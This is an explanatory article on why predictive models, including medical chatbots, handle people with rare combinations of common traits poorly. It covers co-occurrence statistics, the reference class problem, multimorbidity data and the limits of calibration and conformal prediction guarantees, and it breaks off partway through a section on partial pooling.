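# Recognizing people whose combination of common traits is rare in a model's training data

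## What a rare combination of common traits is

A rare combination of common traits is a set of traits that are each common but that very few people have together. Such combinations matter for predictive models, from hospital risk scores to chatbots that answer medical questions, because these models learn from past cases. A model can have thousands of examples of each trait and almost none of the combination. It may then give generic advice that fits the usual person with one of the traits and ignores the others. Whether a model can recognize such a case and lower its confidence is partly a question about counting and partly an old question in the philosophy of probability.

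In an invented example, a pregnant woman of 41 has type 2 diabetes and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Her hospital holds records for 100,000 patients, of whom 8% have diabetes, 5% have atrial fibrillation and 4% are pregnant. None of these traits is unusual, since even the least common is shared by 4,000 patients. If the traits were independent, meaning that having one didn't change the chance of having the others, their frequencies could be multiplied to estimate how many patients have all three. The estimate is 0.08 × 0.05 × 0.04 × 100,000 = 16 patients, but the records contain only 3.

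Dividing 3 by 16 gives a co-occurrence ratio of about 0.19. A ratio of 1 means that the traits occur together as often as they would if they were independent, and a ratio below 1 means that they occur together less often. Data miners call this ratio lift, and its logarithm is pointwise mutual information. The ratio is low here because pregnancy occurs in younger women and atrial fibrillation mostly in old people. With 16 expected, chance alone would produce 3 or fewer in only about one in ten thousand searches.

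The ratio measures how surprising a combination is, while the count measures how many examples of it a model could learn from. The count matters more for the model's reliability. If the ratio had been exactly 1, the hospital would still have only 16 such patients, which is not many to learn from. With the actual ratio but ten million records, it would have 300. The ratio is still useful because it shows how far off an estimate based on single-trait frequencies would be. In this case, that estimate would be about five times the actual number of examples.

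Combining traits also quickly divides people into very small groups. With 20 yes-or-no traits, there are 190 possible pairs, 1,140 possible triples and 1,048,576 possible full descriptions. A cell is the group of people who share one full description. The 100,000 records can occupy at most 100,000 of those million cells, so more than nine in ten are empty even if no trait makes another less likely. Models therefore constantly make predictions for cells absent from their training data, and those predictions are often good, so an empty cell alone is not a reason for alarm.

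### What it is easily confused with

*Beauty and Brains* (Bertens, Vreeken and Siebes, 2015) treats unexpected combinations as a separate class of anomaly. Much like the definition above, it defines them as two patterns that appear together much less often than their separate frequencies would suggest. In its example, about half the people in a dataset drink Coke, the other half drink Pepsi, and almost nobody drinks both. A detector that examines the parts one at a time would not flag someone who drinks both, because each part is common. The proposed score is minus the base-2 logarithm of the co-occurrence ratio. The paper applies it to pairs of patterns; the same formula applied to the pregnant patient's three conditions at once would give about 2.4.

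A single rare trait is easier to find than a rare combination. Few patients have Huntington's disease, so counting the entries in that one column finds them. *A Typology of Data Anomalies* (Foorthuis, 2021) separates cases with an uncommon value from cases with an uncommon combination of values, such as a dog listed as male, a puppy and pregnant. As that example suggests, any count of rare combinations may include errors in the record. One of the hospital's three patients, for instance, might be in the count only because of a typing mistake. Bertens and colleagues think it is hard, perhaps impossible, for a program to tell errors from true exceptions, and they want a person to inspect what the program flags.

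Missing information is a different problem that can lead to the same bad advice. For example, a pupil's reading marks may fall when the school file lacks the hearing test that would explain why. A model may have seen hundreds of pupils with the same hearing loss, and the remedy is to get the test done. More information wouldn't help the pregnant patient, because her record is already complete and each further question leaves fewer training examples that match her.

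Other cases stay ambiguous however much data one has. Suppose 2,000 past pupils had exactly the same marks as a pupil now on the borderline, and 1,000 of them passed the final exam. A forecast of 50% leaves this pupil's result uncertain, but the forecast is well supported, and another 2,000 records would hardly change it. A forecast of 67% based on good outcomes in two of three patients sounds more confident but has almost no evidence behind it. Statisticians call uncertainty that lies in the outcome aleatoric, as with the pupil, and uncertainty that comes from a lack of evidence epistemic, as with the patient. A single probability does not show which kind of uncertainty it reflects.

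Finally, an input can be of an entirely unfamiliar kind, such as a photograph of a skin rash given to a model trained on chest X-rays. Almost everything about the image differs from the training data, and a detector can look for those differences. A rare combination of common traits may have no unfamiliar part for a detector to find.

### When rarity matters

Whether a model needs examples of a combination depends on how the traits act together. At one school, for example, pupils average 60 points on a reading test. Those who joined mid-year average 54, and those with a daily reading tutor average 65. No pupil has yet both joined mid-year and had a tutor. If each trait keeps its own separate effect, the additive prediction for such a pupil is 60 − 6 + 5 = 59. If such pupils later average 59, a model that made this prediction without any examples of them would be right, and a warning that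 their combination is rare would be a false alarm.

Suppose one medicine lowers blood pressure by 10 points and another lowers it by 12, so the additive prediction for a patient on both is a fall of 22. The second medicine also slows the body's breakdown of the first, and the actual fall is 40, enough to make the patient faint. The extra 18 points are the interaction, the part of the outcome that the additive prediction misses.

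| Treatment | Fall in blood pressure if effects add | Fall if the medicines interact |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 10 | 10 |
| Second only | 12 | 12 |
| Both | 22 | 40 |

Records of patients taking neither medicine, or only one, are identical in the two columns. A model trained only on those records cannot distinguish the columns, however many records it has and however well it fits them. But a pharmacologist who knows that the same liver enzyme clears both drugs would suspect that the right-hand column is correct without having seen any patients on both, and a language model trained on pharmacology texts might in principle make the same inference. The claim that a model "cannot know" therefore applies to what it can learn from counts of similar people.

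The claim that effects add is also meaningless until the scale is specified. In *Probable Probabilities*, the philosopher John Pollock describes a disease with a base rate of 10% and two tests, each of which on its own raises the probability to 40% when positive. If both are positive, adding percentage points gives 10 + 30 + 30 = 70%. Adding on the log-odds scale, as a standard logistic regression does, multiplies the odds. The base odds are 1 to 9 and each test multiplies them by 6, which gives 4 to 1, or 80%. Multiplying the risk by 4 for each test gives 160%, which is impossible. If the true probability is 80%, the tests therefore interact on the percentage-point scale but not on the log-odds scale. Every model that gives an estimate for an unseen cell relies on some such scale, usually without anyone having chosen it for that case.

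### Which group a person belongs to

The arithmetic raises what philosophers call the reference class problem. A probability for one person has to come from the rate in some group, but each person belongs to many groups with different rates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* uses the example of its author's chance of living to 80. He is a man, a non-smoker, and a philosophy professor with two vowels in his surname, and each of these groups presumably has its own survival rate. If probabilities are frequencies, there seems to be no single answer.

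The narrowest group, the people who share every known trait, can be too small to give a useful rate. A fine enough description makes everyone unique, and a group of one can only have a rate of 0 or 100%. More generally, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a group of *n* people can only produce rates in steps of 1/*n*. The hospital's three patients can only yield a complication rate of 0, 33%, 67% or 100%.

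The Victorian logician John Venn saw this and noted that, in practice, people drop one trait after another, widening the group until it has enough cases for a steady average. Each step makes the average more reliable but the group less like the person. This works tolerably well when each wider group contains the narrower one. Venn's harder case was a consumptive Englishman who is thinking of going to Madeira. Suppose that nine in ten English people are harmed by living there, and that nine in ten consumptives are helped. Both figures can be true, but they point in opposite directions, and neither group contains the other. Most people would go with the figure for consumptives, because lungs matter more to health than birthplace does. Venn replied that this judgment uses knowledge from outside the figures. The figures alone are compatible with nearly all consumptive English people dying in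 Madeira, and with nearly all of them recovering.

Hans Reichenbach, whose theory of probability appeared in English in 1949, turned the practice into a rule: use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. When two classes overlap and there are no statistics for the overlap, he held that no conclusion can be drawn until more data is collected. A model that followed this rule strictly would draw no conclusions about combinations of traits missing from its training data.

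Two later philosophers thought it too strict. Pollock accepted that rates for two traits logically leave the rate for both anywhere between 0 and 1, but argued that we should expect some values far more than others. Of all the subsets of ten million objects, 99% have a size within 0.08% of five million. Similarly, in nearly all arrangements of the world that fit the known rates, the rate for the overlap is close to one value, which is 80% in the example of the two tests. Paul Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, reaches a similar kind of rule in a different way. If 60% of the residents on the south side of a building own cars, and 40% of those on the third floor do, Thorn's formula gives a resident in both groups a 50% chance of owning one.

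The two rules disagree. Thorn's formula leaves out the base rate, so it matches Pollock's only when that rate is one half. For the two test results of 40%, Thorn's formula gives 31% and Pollock's gives 80%. In a clinic, that difference could decide whether a patient is sent home or treated. Pollock makes the same objection to an older rule that ignores the base rate, arguing that two positive tests should not make a disease less likely than one does.

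Pollock's own rule is the better default for a case like that one, but it lapses when the traits are causally connected, as Pollock says of the independence assumption. Such connections are common in the body, and a co-occurrence ratio of 0.19 is itself a sign that something links the pregnant patient's conditions. The formula gives a sensible first guess about her, but no reason to be confident in it.

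Treating a probability as a degree of belief rather than a frequency doesn't solve the reference class problem either. Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem also arises in other interpretations of probability. In *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, Devanesan (2023) objects to the philosopher Jonathan Fuller's proposal that doctors should read probabilities as degrees of belief about the individual patient. Devanesan argues that the real problem is deciding which objective considerations should count in that judgment, and that reinterpreting the probability doesn't settle this.

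Psychologists had a similar dispute. In the 1940s Gordon Allport argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending. Paul Meehl took up the dispute in a 1954 book on clinical and statistical prediction, which supplied its best-known example. A formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that the professor has just broken a leg. No sensible person would stay with 90%, even though the formula doesn't account for broken legs and nobody has statistics on how often people with broken legs go to the cinema.

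The broken leg resembles a rare combination in that the relevant count is missing, but the two differ in other ways. The formula leaves out the leg, while the pregnant patient's three conditions are all in her record and a model may use every one of them. Everybody also knows at once which way to correct the forecast for the leg, whereas a doctor may know only that the usual forecast for the patient is suspect. Meehl was wary of letting people declare exceptions freely, since the studies reviewed in the book found that clinicians had little advantage over simple formulas. Every patient is unique in some way, so being unique is not enough to justify an exception. For example, two vowels in a surname make a professor's description rarer but have no bearing on how long he lives. The combinations that deserve a warning are those whose traits plausibly act together on the outcome, and they can't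 be identified by counting cells alone.

### How to measure confidence

A model's confidence is the probability it gives, in numbers or words, that its answer is right. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the model is right. If a model is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The philosopher Frank Ramsey described a similar idea in 1926, when he wrote that the best degree of belief that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome will in general equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome.

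To measure calibration error, one sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 48 right, then gives 40 answers at 60% confidence and gets 24 right. The first bin has a gap of 10 points and the second has none, so the calibration error is 6 points.

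A model can score perfectly on this measure and still be of little use. If 72% of its answers are right, it only has to attach 72% to each one. The Brier score is harder to satisfy this way because it rewards a model for separating reliable answers from unreliable ones, as well as for being calibrated. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so lower is better. An answer given at 90% scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, while an answer given at 50% scores 0.25 either way.

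In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence passes a threshold, and otherwise abstains or refers the case to a person. The share of cases it answers is its coverage. With a threshold of 80%, the model in the example above answers 60 of its 100 cases, a coverage of 60%, and its error rate falls from 28% to 20%. The method protects someone with a rare combination of traits only if the model's confidence falls below the threshold for that person, so it would not stop a wrong answer given with 95% confidence.

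A model's failure on a rare combination of traits will not show up in average scores. Suppose the hospital's model gives wrong answers, at 95% confidence, for all three pregnant patients with diabetes and atrial fibrillation. Across 100,000 records, those errors can shift the overall calibration error by at most about 0.003 percentage points. The usual remedy is subgroup evaluation, which measures accuracy or calibration separately for each group, but it helps little here. Three errors lower accuracy by less than a tenth of a point among the 4,000 pregnant patients, and by half as much among the 8,000 with diabetes. The failure would show plainly only in an audit of patients with all three traits, which would include just three people.

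## How many people have a rare combination

Real medical records divide into small groups much as the invented hospital's do. In 2008, the fee-for-service part of Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and some disabled people, had 32.2 million beneficiaries. Medicare groups their diagnoses into several dozen disease categories. About 35% of the beneficiaries had no disease in any category, and another 33% had one of the 100 most common combinations of diseases. The other 32%, about 10.3 million people, had more than 2 million different combinations, with an average of roughly five people per combination. They accounted for 79% of spending.

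Cells shrink quickly as illnesses accumulate, as MaCurdy and Bhattacharya (2017), in *Challenges in Controlling Medicare Spending*, found in the 2009 records of 32.9 million beneficiaries. They noted which illnesses each person had in each month, first with a list of 44 illnesses and then with 71 finer categories that separate some illnesses by severity. Dividing their patient-months by the number of combinations gives these averages:

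| Illnesses at once | Patient-months | Months per combination, 44 illnesses | Months per combination, 71 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48.8 million | 52,000 | 5,800 |
| 3 | 24.5 million | 2,300 | 220 |
| 4 | 12.9 million | 210 | 29 |
| 6 | 4.2 million | 14 | 4 |
| 8 | 1.5 million | 4 | 2 |

Patients with two illnesses had 932 of the 946 possible pairs, and the average pair occurred often. Patients with six illnesses had about 306,000 different combinations, with an average of 14 patient-months each. People who reached six illnesses had exactly six for about two and a half months, so 14 patient-months is equivalent to five or six people. A few common combinations raise these averages, so the typical combination has fewer people.

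Many people have a rare combination of conditions even when the list of conditions is short. Koné Pefoyo, Bronskill and colleagues (2015), in *The increasing burden and complexity of multimorbidity*, looked for 16 conditions in the records of Ontario's 13 million residents. Five combinations covered half of the people with exactly two conditions. Among people with five or more, 243 combinations covered half and 2,744 covered 80%. The remaining 20%, about 70,000 people, had rarer combinations.

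In *Multimorbidity combinations, costs of hospital care and potentially preventable emergency admissions*, Stokes, Guthrie and colleagues (2021) checked records back to 2009 for 28 chronic conditions in the 8.4 million people admitted to English hospitals in 2017/18, excluding maternity admissions. About 2.7 million patients had at least two of the conditions, in 63,124 different combinations. The most common combination was diabetes and hypertension (high blood pressure) with none of the other 26 conditions, which 171,420 people had, or 6.4% of the patients with at least two.

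When Stokes and colleagues ranked combinations by cost per patient, nine of the top ten each occurred in only one patient. One of these patients had chronic kidney disease, chronic lung disease, diabetes, an underactive thyroid, irritable bowel syndrome and severe constipation. Each of those conditions affected at least 100,000 patients in the data. If the conditions were independent, one would expect about 0.1 patients with all six, so finding one does not suggest that they occur together less often than chance would predict. The invented pregnant patient was rare partly because her conditions seldom occur together, whereas this patient was rare mainly because the product of six modest frequencies is very small. Most rare combinations in long medical records are probably rare for the latter reason.

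Treatment histories also vary a great deal. In *Characterizing treatment pathways at scale using the OHDSI network*, Hripcsak, Ryan and colleagues (2016) used 11 databases from four countries, with about 250 million patient records. For each person newly treated for diabetes, depression or hypertension, they listed the drugs taken over the next three years in the order the person started them. Among 327,110 diabetes patients, 10% had a sequence that nobody else shared, as did 11% of 264,841 patients with depression and 24% of 1,182,792 with hypertension. By contrast, 29% of the diabetes patients took only metformin.

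These percentages are weaker evidence about rare traits than they appear. A pathway includes the order of the drugs, and five drugs can be taken in 120 orders, so two patients with the same illnesses and the same five drugs may not match. Hripcsak and colleagues describe the hypertension patients as having no match in a population of 250 million, but a match could only come from the 1.18 million who met the study's strict conditions. The researchers also think much of the variation reflects trial and error by doctors rather than differences between patients.

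### Combinations that are common

Many combinations are common. Schiltz (2022), in *Prevalence of multimorbidity combinations and their association with medical costs*, searched a US household survey of 89,947 adults for combinations of 20 chronic conditions. At least a million adults were being treated for each of 223 combinations. The most common was hypertension with high cholesterol, at 30.8 million people, and 11.5 million also had diabetes.

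This doesn't contradict the Medicare figures, because Schiltz counted people with *at least* the named conditions, whereas the Medicare and English counts are of people with *exactly* those conditions. Someone with six conditions has only one exact combination, but also belongs to 15 pairs and 20 triples. Choosing which of these groups to base the patient's forecast on is an example of the reference class problem. The overlap is large even for familiar pairs. In *A practice-based analysis of combinations of diseases in patients*, 94% of primary care patients aged 65 or older with both hypertension and osteoarthritis had further problems, so a guideline written for that pair alone would fully describe very few of them.

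Longer combinations are also less likely to be common. In Schiltz's survey, 74 of the 190 possible pairs reached a million adults, compared with 115 of the 1,140 triples and 34 of the 4,845 sets of four. All 223 had a co-occurrence ratio above 1, and the ratio reached 38.6 for hypertension, high cholesterol, diabetes and cardiovascular disease together. Selection explains some of this, since conditions that tend to occur together are more likely to reach a million people. The survey is also too small to measure rare combinations well. Each respondent represents about 2,800 adults, so a combination that a few hundred Americans have would probably not appear at all.

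### Overlapping needs at school

The best official education figures are for English learners, pupils who are still learning the language they are taught in. In *Assessing English Learners when Conducting Comprehensive Special Education Evaluations*, Madsen and Morin cite US federal data for 2019–20 showing that about 15.5% of English learners had an identified disability, compared with 14% of all pupils. The co-occurrence ratio of the two traits is therefore about 1.1. The Council for Exceptional Children's *English Language Learners* puts the number of English learners with disabilities at about 718,000, so a model trained on national school records would have many examples of them.

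But "disability" is a broad label. The National Center for Education Statistics reports that 7.5 million pupils, or 15% of public school enrolment, received services under the US disability education law in 2022–23. They range from children with a mild speech difficulty to children who are deaf. A teacher with a deaf pupil who has just arrived from Vietnam needs to know how many pupils share that profile, which totals for two broad labels don't show.

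The labels may also be wrong. EdSurge's *Data Shows More Discipline, Less College Prep for Students With Disabilities* (2025) reports that multilingual pupils made up 13% of pupils with disabilities in traditional public schools in 2021–22, and that their share is growing. It quotes a concern that schools may be identifying a disability in some pupils who really need more help with English. Such a pupil would be counted in the wrong group and given advice meant for that group.

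The education data are thin. These figures include no count of exact combinations like the one from English hospitals, and good national figures for gifted pupils with a learning disability are hard to find. Such a count would depend on schools testing for both traits, and a bright pupil who reads at an average level may get neither label. Even for English learners with disabilities, a large group, *The Intersection of Language and Disability* (Kangas, Dai and Ardasheva, 2024) reports that understanding of how these pupils are doing nationally is limited.

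### How record-keeping changes the count

The number of rare combinations depends heavily on the list of traits. When Stokes and colleagues cut their list from 28 conditions to 15, the number of combinations fell from 63,124 to 5,869. The patients were the same, but many who had looked unusual now shared a cell with others. In the Medicare table, finer categories cut the average cell for two illnesses from 52,000 patient-months to 5,800. Neither kind of list is the correct one, because a coarse list can put early and late cancer in the same cell and a fine list can separate patients whose differences don't affect the outcome.

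Even researchers with records for almost a whole country have to simplify. In *Combinations of multiple long term conditions and risk of hospital admission*, Islam, Shabnam and colleagues (2024) used data on 48.3 million adults in England and a list of 59 conditions, and put the number of combinations at over 500,000. Reducing the list to 19 conditions still left more than 52,000, so they estimated risks for only ten combinations per outcome. Many of the other groups would have had too few hospital admissions or deaths for a precise estimate, and testing thousands of groups would have produced many false findings. They also doubted that a family doctor could use such detailed results in a short appointment.

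The count also depends on which records are used. Isaac, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in multimorbidity estimates due to clinical coding*, studied 7.2 million adults in England who had at least two conditions according to their family doctors' and hospital records combined. The family doctors' records alone showed two or more conditions for 92.3% of them, and the hospital records alone for only 63.2%. Among people aged 18 to 39, the hospital figure was 43%. A model that reads only hospital records would therefore put many people with several conditions in the much larger groups with one condition or none, and would not flag them as unusual. The gap was also wider for Black patients than for white patients, so a rarity detector that used only hospital records would probably miss more of the Black patients' combinations.

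A count can miss a combination completely because of who the study excludes. Stokes and colleagues left out maternity admissions, and Hripcsak and colleagues excluded patients with pregnancy records, so neither count was designed to include someone like the pregnant patient with diabetes and atrial fibrillation.

### Whether rarity calls for different care

These counts don't show whether people with a rare combination need different treatment, but spending figures are a hint that many do. In MaCurdy and Bhattacharya's data, a month of care cost an average of $424 for a patient with one illness and almost exactly double, $845, for a patient with two. If costs kept adding up this way, a patient with six illnesses would cost about $2,540, but the actual average was $5,602. MaCurdy and Bhattacharya suggest that costs rise faster because illnesses limit each other's treatment. For example, an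 ACE inhibitor, a standard drug for heart failure, may be unsuitable for a patient who takes anti-inflammatory painkillers for something else. They also suggest that doctors resort to trial and error because there is so little evidence on unusual combinations.

However, patients with six illnesses are more likely to have expensive ones, such as respiratory arrest, and the comparison doesn't account for which illnesses they have. Some of the extra $3,060 may therefore come from the mix of illnesses rather than any interaction between them. Higher spending also doesn't show that the usual treatments work less well.

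Clinical trials give more direct evidence on that question, and it suggests the opposite. Hanlon, Butterly and colleagues (2023) reanalysed individual data from 120 drug trials with 128,331 participants in *Treatment effect modification due to comorbidity*. For each trial, they estimated whether the drug's effect changed with the number of other conditions a patient had, and with each of the six most common ones. They then pooled the estimates by type of drug and found no evidence that other conditions changed how well the treatments worked. The estimated change was precise and close to zero for one class of diabetes drugs, but the estimate for steroids in asthma was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable change.

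This is good evidence that a common second or third condition usually doesn't reduce a drug's benefit. It is much weaker evidence about patients with the rarest combinations. Few trial participants had more than three other conditions, and the analysis tested conditions one at a time or by their total number, so it could miss a particular set of three that interact badly. A drug can also keep its benefit but become more dangerous when taken with another drug.

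### How many people a rarity warning would flag

Suppose a tool with access to all the 2008 Medicare records flagged every patient whose exact set of diseases had fewer than 100 matches. The published totals give only a range for how many people it would flag. If 10.3 million people have 2 million different sets, at most about 84,000 of those sets can have 100 people or more. Each of the other 1.9 million sets has at least one person, so the tool would flag at least 6% of all beneficiaries. It could flag as many as 32%, which is about half of those with any listed disease.

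A smaller set of records would produce more warnings. A hospital with 100,000 similar patients would be expected to have fewer than 100 matches for any set of diseases that fewer than about 32,000 beneficiaries had nationally. The warnings would also be concentrated among the sickest patients, whose doctors would see warnings repeatedly and might start to ignore them.

Counting pairs instead of exact sets would remove most of these warnings. A patient with six illnesses may have no exact match, but most of the 15 pairs among those illnesses will have thousands of examples. If illnesses interact only in pairs, a model could have enough data for this patient. But a pair-based rule would not flag a patient who is in danger only because three particular conditions occur together.

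## What statistical theory lets a model promise one person

Suppose that one of the hospital's three pregnant patients with diabetes and atrial fibrillation had a serious complication. The observed rate is 33%, but three patients are too few to rule out much, and the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 91%. The interval excludes a true rate only if the chance of a count this high, or the chance of a count this low, would be below 2.5% at that rate. At a true rate of 1%, the chance of at least one complication would be 3%, and at 90%, the chance of no more than one would also be 3%. If none of the three had had a complication, the interval would still have reached 71%.

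To estimate a rate of 30% with a standard error of 5 percentage points, the hospital would need 84 matching patients, because √(0.3 × 0.7 / 84) is 0.05. An estimate with that standard error is usually within 10 points of the true rate. If the three conditions were independent, 16 patients in every 100,000 would match, so the hospital would need 525,000 records. At the actual rate of 3 in 100,000, it would need 2.8 million.

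Any useful guarantee for this patient therefore has to use data from other patients. Nearly all the guarantees statisticians have found hold on average over some group, and for someone with a rare combination of traits, much depends on how large that group is.

### Ranges that are right on average

Conformal prediction turns the output of any model into a range with a known success rate. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple version. A hospital fits a model to some of its patients' records, tests it on the held-out patients, and ranks the errors from smallest to largest. With 99 held-out patients, it takes the 95th smallest error and puts a margin of that size on either side of each new prediction. A new patient's error is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it stays within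 the margin at least 95% of the time. This works even with a bad model, although the ranges are then wide. It only requires new patients to come from the same population as the old ones.

Coverage is the share of ranges that contain the true value. (In selective prediction, it means the share of cases a model answers.) The 95% here is coverage over all patients. The two medicines jointly lower blood pressure by 40 points, but adding their separate effects gives 22. With a margin of 8 points, a model that adds the effects gives patients on both medicines a range of 14 to 30, which is wrong for nearly all of them. The guarantee still holds as long as few patients take both. In a similar example from Barber and colleagues, a doctor's ranges are right for 95% of patients overall but for none under 25.

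Overall coverage is an average of the coverage in each cell, weighted by the cell's share of the population. It can therefore be 95% even if 5% of patients, or 5,000 people at this hospital, get a wrong range every time. Average calibration has the same weakness. An average gives large groups some protection, but it gives none to a cell of three people. If a model's ranges covered 95% of Medicare beneficiaries, they would have to cover at least 84% of the third or so who had less common combinations of diseases, because even if every error fell on that group, only 16% of its members would get a wrong range.

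An obvious repair is to rank the errors separately within each cell. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves that this gives every cell its own 95% guarantee, but the ranges can be very wide in small cells. With three matching patients, a new patient's error can land in any of four places among theirs, so a margin as large as the biggest of the three errors is only guaranteed to cover the new error 75% of the time. For 95%, a cell needs at least 19 held-out patients. With fewer, the formula returns an infinitely wide range. For a yes-or-no outcome, this amounts to telling the patient that she either will or won't have a complication. An infinite range does at least warn that the cell is nearly empty.

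### Why no method can cover every individual

No method can avoid this problem without making assumptions about the population. Vladimir Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that any method that guarantees 95% coverage for every individual, whatever the population is like, must produce ranges that are infinitely wide on average. The proof applies when no two people have exactly the same description, as when records include finely measured quantities such as weight.

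Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short version of the proof. It takes any patient and any outcome, even an absurd one such as a 500-point fall in blood pressure. It then compares the real population with a second one that is identical, except that one person in a billion is an exact copy of this patient and always has that outcome. A method that works for every individual in every population must include 500 in the range for this patient's description at least 95% of the time in the second population. But a sample of 100,000 records from that population would contain a copy only about once in 10,000 tries. The rest of the time, nothing in the records distinguishes the two populations, so the method must include 500 almost as often in the real one. The same argument works for every other number.

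Doctors would reasonably dismiss the second population, but doing so is an assumption, and the theorem only rules out guarantees that make no assumptions. The theorem matters for rare combinations because a dangerous interaction is like a milder version of the imaginary copies, an exception confined to people who hardly appear in the records. When a model gives a narrow range for such a person, that range depends on an assumption about how traits combine, which the records can't confirm for that person.

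Estimating a patient's risk is no easier than predicting the outcome. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, required only that intervals contain the patient's true risk 95% of the time, on average over patients. If every patient has a risk of 30% and no two descriptions match, Barber's formula implies that intervals built without assumptions about the data's distribution must span at least 92 percentage points on average, even with unlimited records. Each description occurs only once, with one outcome, so the records would look the same if 30% of patients were certain to have the complication and the other 70% were certain not to.

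Yes-or-no traits are easier because descriptions repeat. If the million or so cells formed by 20 such traits were equally common, 100,000 records would include about 4,800 pairs of patients who match exactly. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (Lee and Barber, 2021) uses such matches to check a model. Multiplying the model's errors for the two patients in a pair cancels the random parts on average and leaves the square of the model's true error for that cell. Averaging these products over many pairs shows how far off the model typically is. Intervals for the average outcome in a cell can therefore become narrow with more data, even when most cells have no patients, provided the number of cells that people occupy is well below the square of the number of records. The guarantee is still an average over patients, so a model that is accurate for typical cells could be badly wrong for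 the three pregnant women.

### Groups above a minimum size

Barber and colleagues tried a compromise that guarantees 95% coverage for every group making up at least 10% of the population. A crude method is to use 99.5% ranges for everyone. Even if all the errors fell in one group of that size, they would affect only 5% of its members. The researchers proved that when no two people share a description, no method can do meaningfully better than this.

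The table applies the same calculation to smaller groups. The margins are calculated on the assumption that errors follow a bell curve. The last column gives the smallest number of held-out patients for which conformal prediction produces a finite range.

| Smallest protected group | Overall coverage needed | Margin, in standard deviations | Held-out patients needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 95% | 2.0 | 19 |
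| 10% of patients | 99.5% | 2.8 | 199 |
| 1% of patients | 99.95% | 3.5 | 1,999 |
| 3 in 100,000 | 99.99985% | 4.8 | about 667,000 |

To protect groups as small as the three pregnant patients, the hospital would need more than six times as many records as it has. Every other patient, including those with thousands of matches, would also get a range about two and a half times as wide as before.

The compromise makes the ranges so wide because it covers every conceivable group, including groups whose members have nothing in common. Barber and colleagues show that narrower ranges are possible if the hospital lists its groups in advance, such as men under 25 and men aged 25 to 35, and keeps the list simple enough for the number of records. Other researchers have added assumptions instead. According to *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025), Zhang and Candès came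 close to individual guarantees by assuming that the errors follow a mixture of distributions.

### Calibration for many groups at once

A similar approach exists for predicted probabilities. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) call a model multicalibrated if it is calibrated, within a chosen tolerance, on all but a small fraction of each group on a list. The groups can overlap, and the list can be long. They suggest, for example, including groups defined by any four attributes, which for 20 traits means thousands of groups.

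The most basic version of the algorithm starts by predicting 50% for everyone. It then goes through the list of groups and compares each group's average prediction with the observed rate. If the gap is larger than the tolerance, it shifts every prediction in the group by the size of the gap. The full version makes the same comparison separately for members with high, middling and low predictions.

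Suppose that 300 of the hospital's patients are both pregnant and diabetic, and that their predictions average 10% but 18% have complications. The algorithm adds 8 points to all 300 predictions. This may push the average for the 8,000 patients with diabetes outside the tolerance, so the algorithm keeps going through the list until every group is within it. The process must end, because each correction reduces the squared error over the whole population and that error can't fall below zero. For the same reason, multicalibration causes almost no loss of overall accuracy.

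But the list can only include groups above a minimum size. If the three patients were a group on the list, the algorithm would set their predictions to 33% because one of them had a complication, but an interval of 1% to 91% gives that figure little support. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove how many records are enough for a given minimum size, and lowering the minimum from 1% of patients to 3 in 100,000 multiplies that number by about 6,000. The same shortage of patients limits recalibrating a clinical risk score by subgroup.

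The three women benefit from belonging to larger groups on the list, but not reliably. Suppose their true risk is 70%, and the corrected model gives them 18%, like the other pregnant patients with diabetes. Each prediction is 52 points too low, but the three errors change the average for all 300 patients by only about half a point, so the model passes if the tolerance is a few points. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that protecting every subgroup would require essentially perfect predictions, which nobody can learn from a small sample.

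### Guarantees for language models that abstain

Guarantees for selective prediction by language models are also averages. In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) start with any score of a model's uncertainty about an answer. They take a set of questions with known answers, try many thresholds on the score, and count the errors among the answers that pass each one. For each threshold, they compute a cautious upper limit on the true error rate. One of their two formulas for this limit is the exact method that gives the interval of 1% to 91% for the three patients. They then choose the threshold that lets through the most answers while keeping the upper limit below a target.

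The result limits the error rate among all the answers the system gives, if future questions come from the same source as the test questions. If the system gives 10,000 answers and 5% are wrong, the 500 errors could include every answer about a patient with a rare combination. A guarantee for one combination would need test questions about patients who have it. If the system answered three such questions and got all three right, that would only show, with 95% confidence, that its error rate for that combination is below 63%. To show that the rate is below 10%, it would have to answer 29 questions and get all 29 right.

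Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, object that earlier guarantees of this kind are calibrated over the whole population at once. Their medical system samples eight answers to each question from a small open-weight model. On one benchmark of medical exam questions, all eight answers agreed from the start on 746 questions, and 100 of those unanimous answers were wrong. They therefore set a separate threshold for unanimous questions, based on whether the reasons behind the eight answers support one another and whether the answer survives a search for contrary evidence. With a target of at most 15% errors, the system answered 55% of the unanimous questions and got 9% of those wrong.

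This guarantee is finer than a population-wide one, but it groups questions by how much the model's answers agree, not by the kind of patient they concern. Eight samples could easily give the same generic advice for a patient with a rare combination of traits. That question would then join many easy ones in the unanimous group, and an error on it would barely change the group's error rate.

### Making the best guess from three patients

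A doctor still needs an estimate for the patient, with or without a guarantee. Statisticians have a standard method for such cases, called partial pooling, which mixes the rate in the patient's cell with the additive prediction:

estimate = *w* × cell's rate + (1 − *w*) × additive prediction

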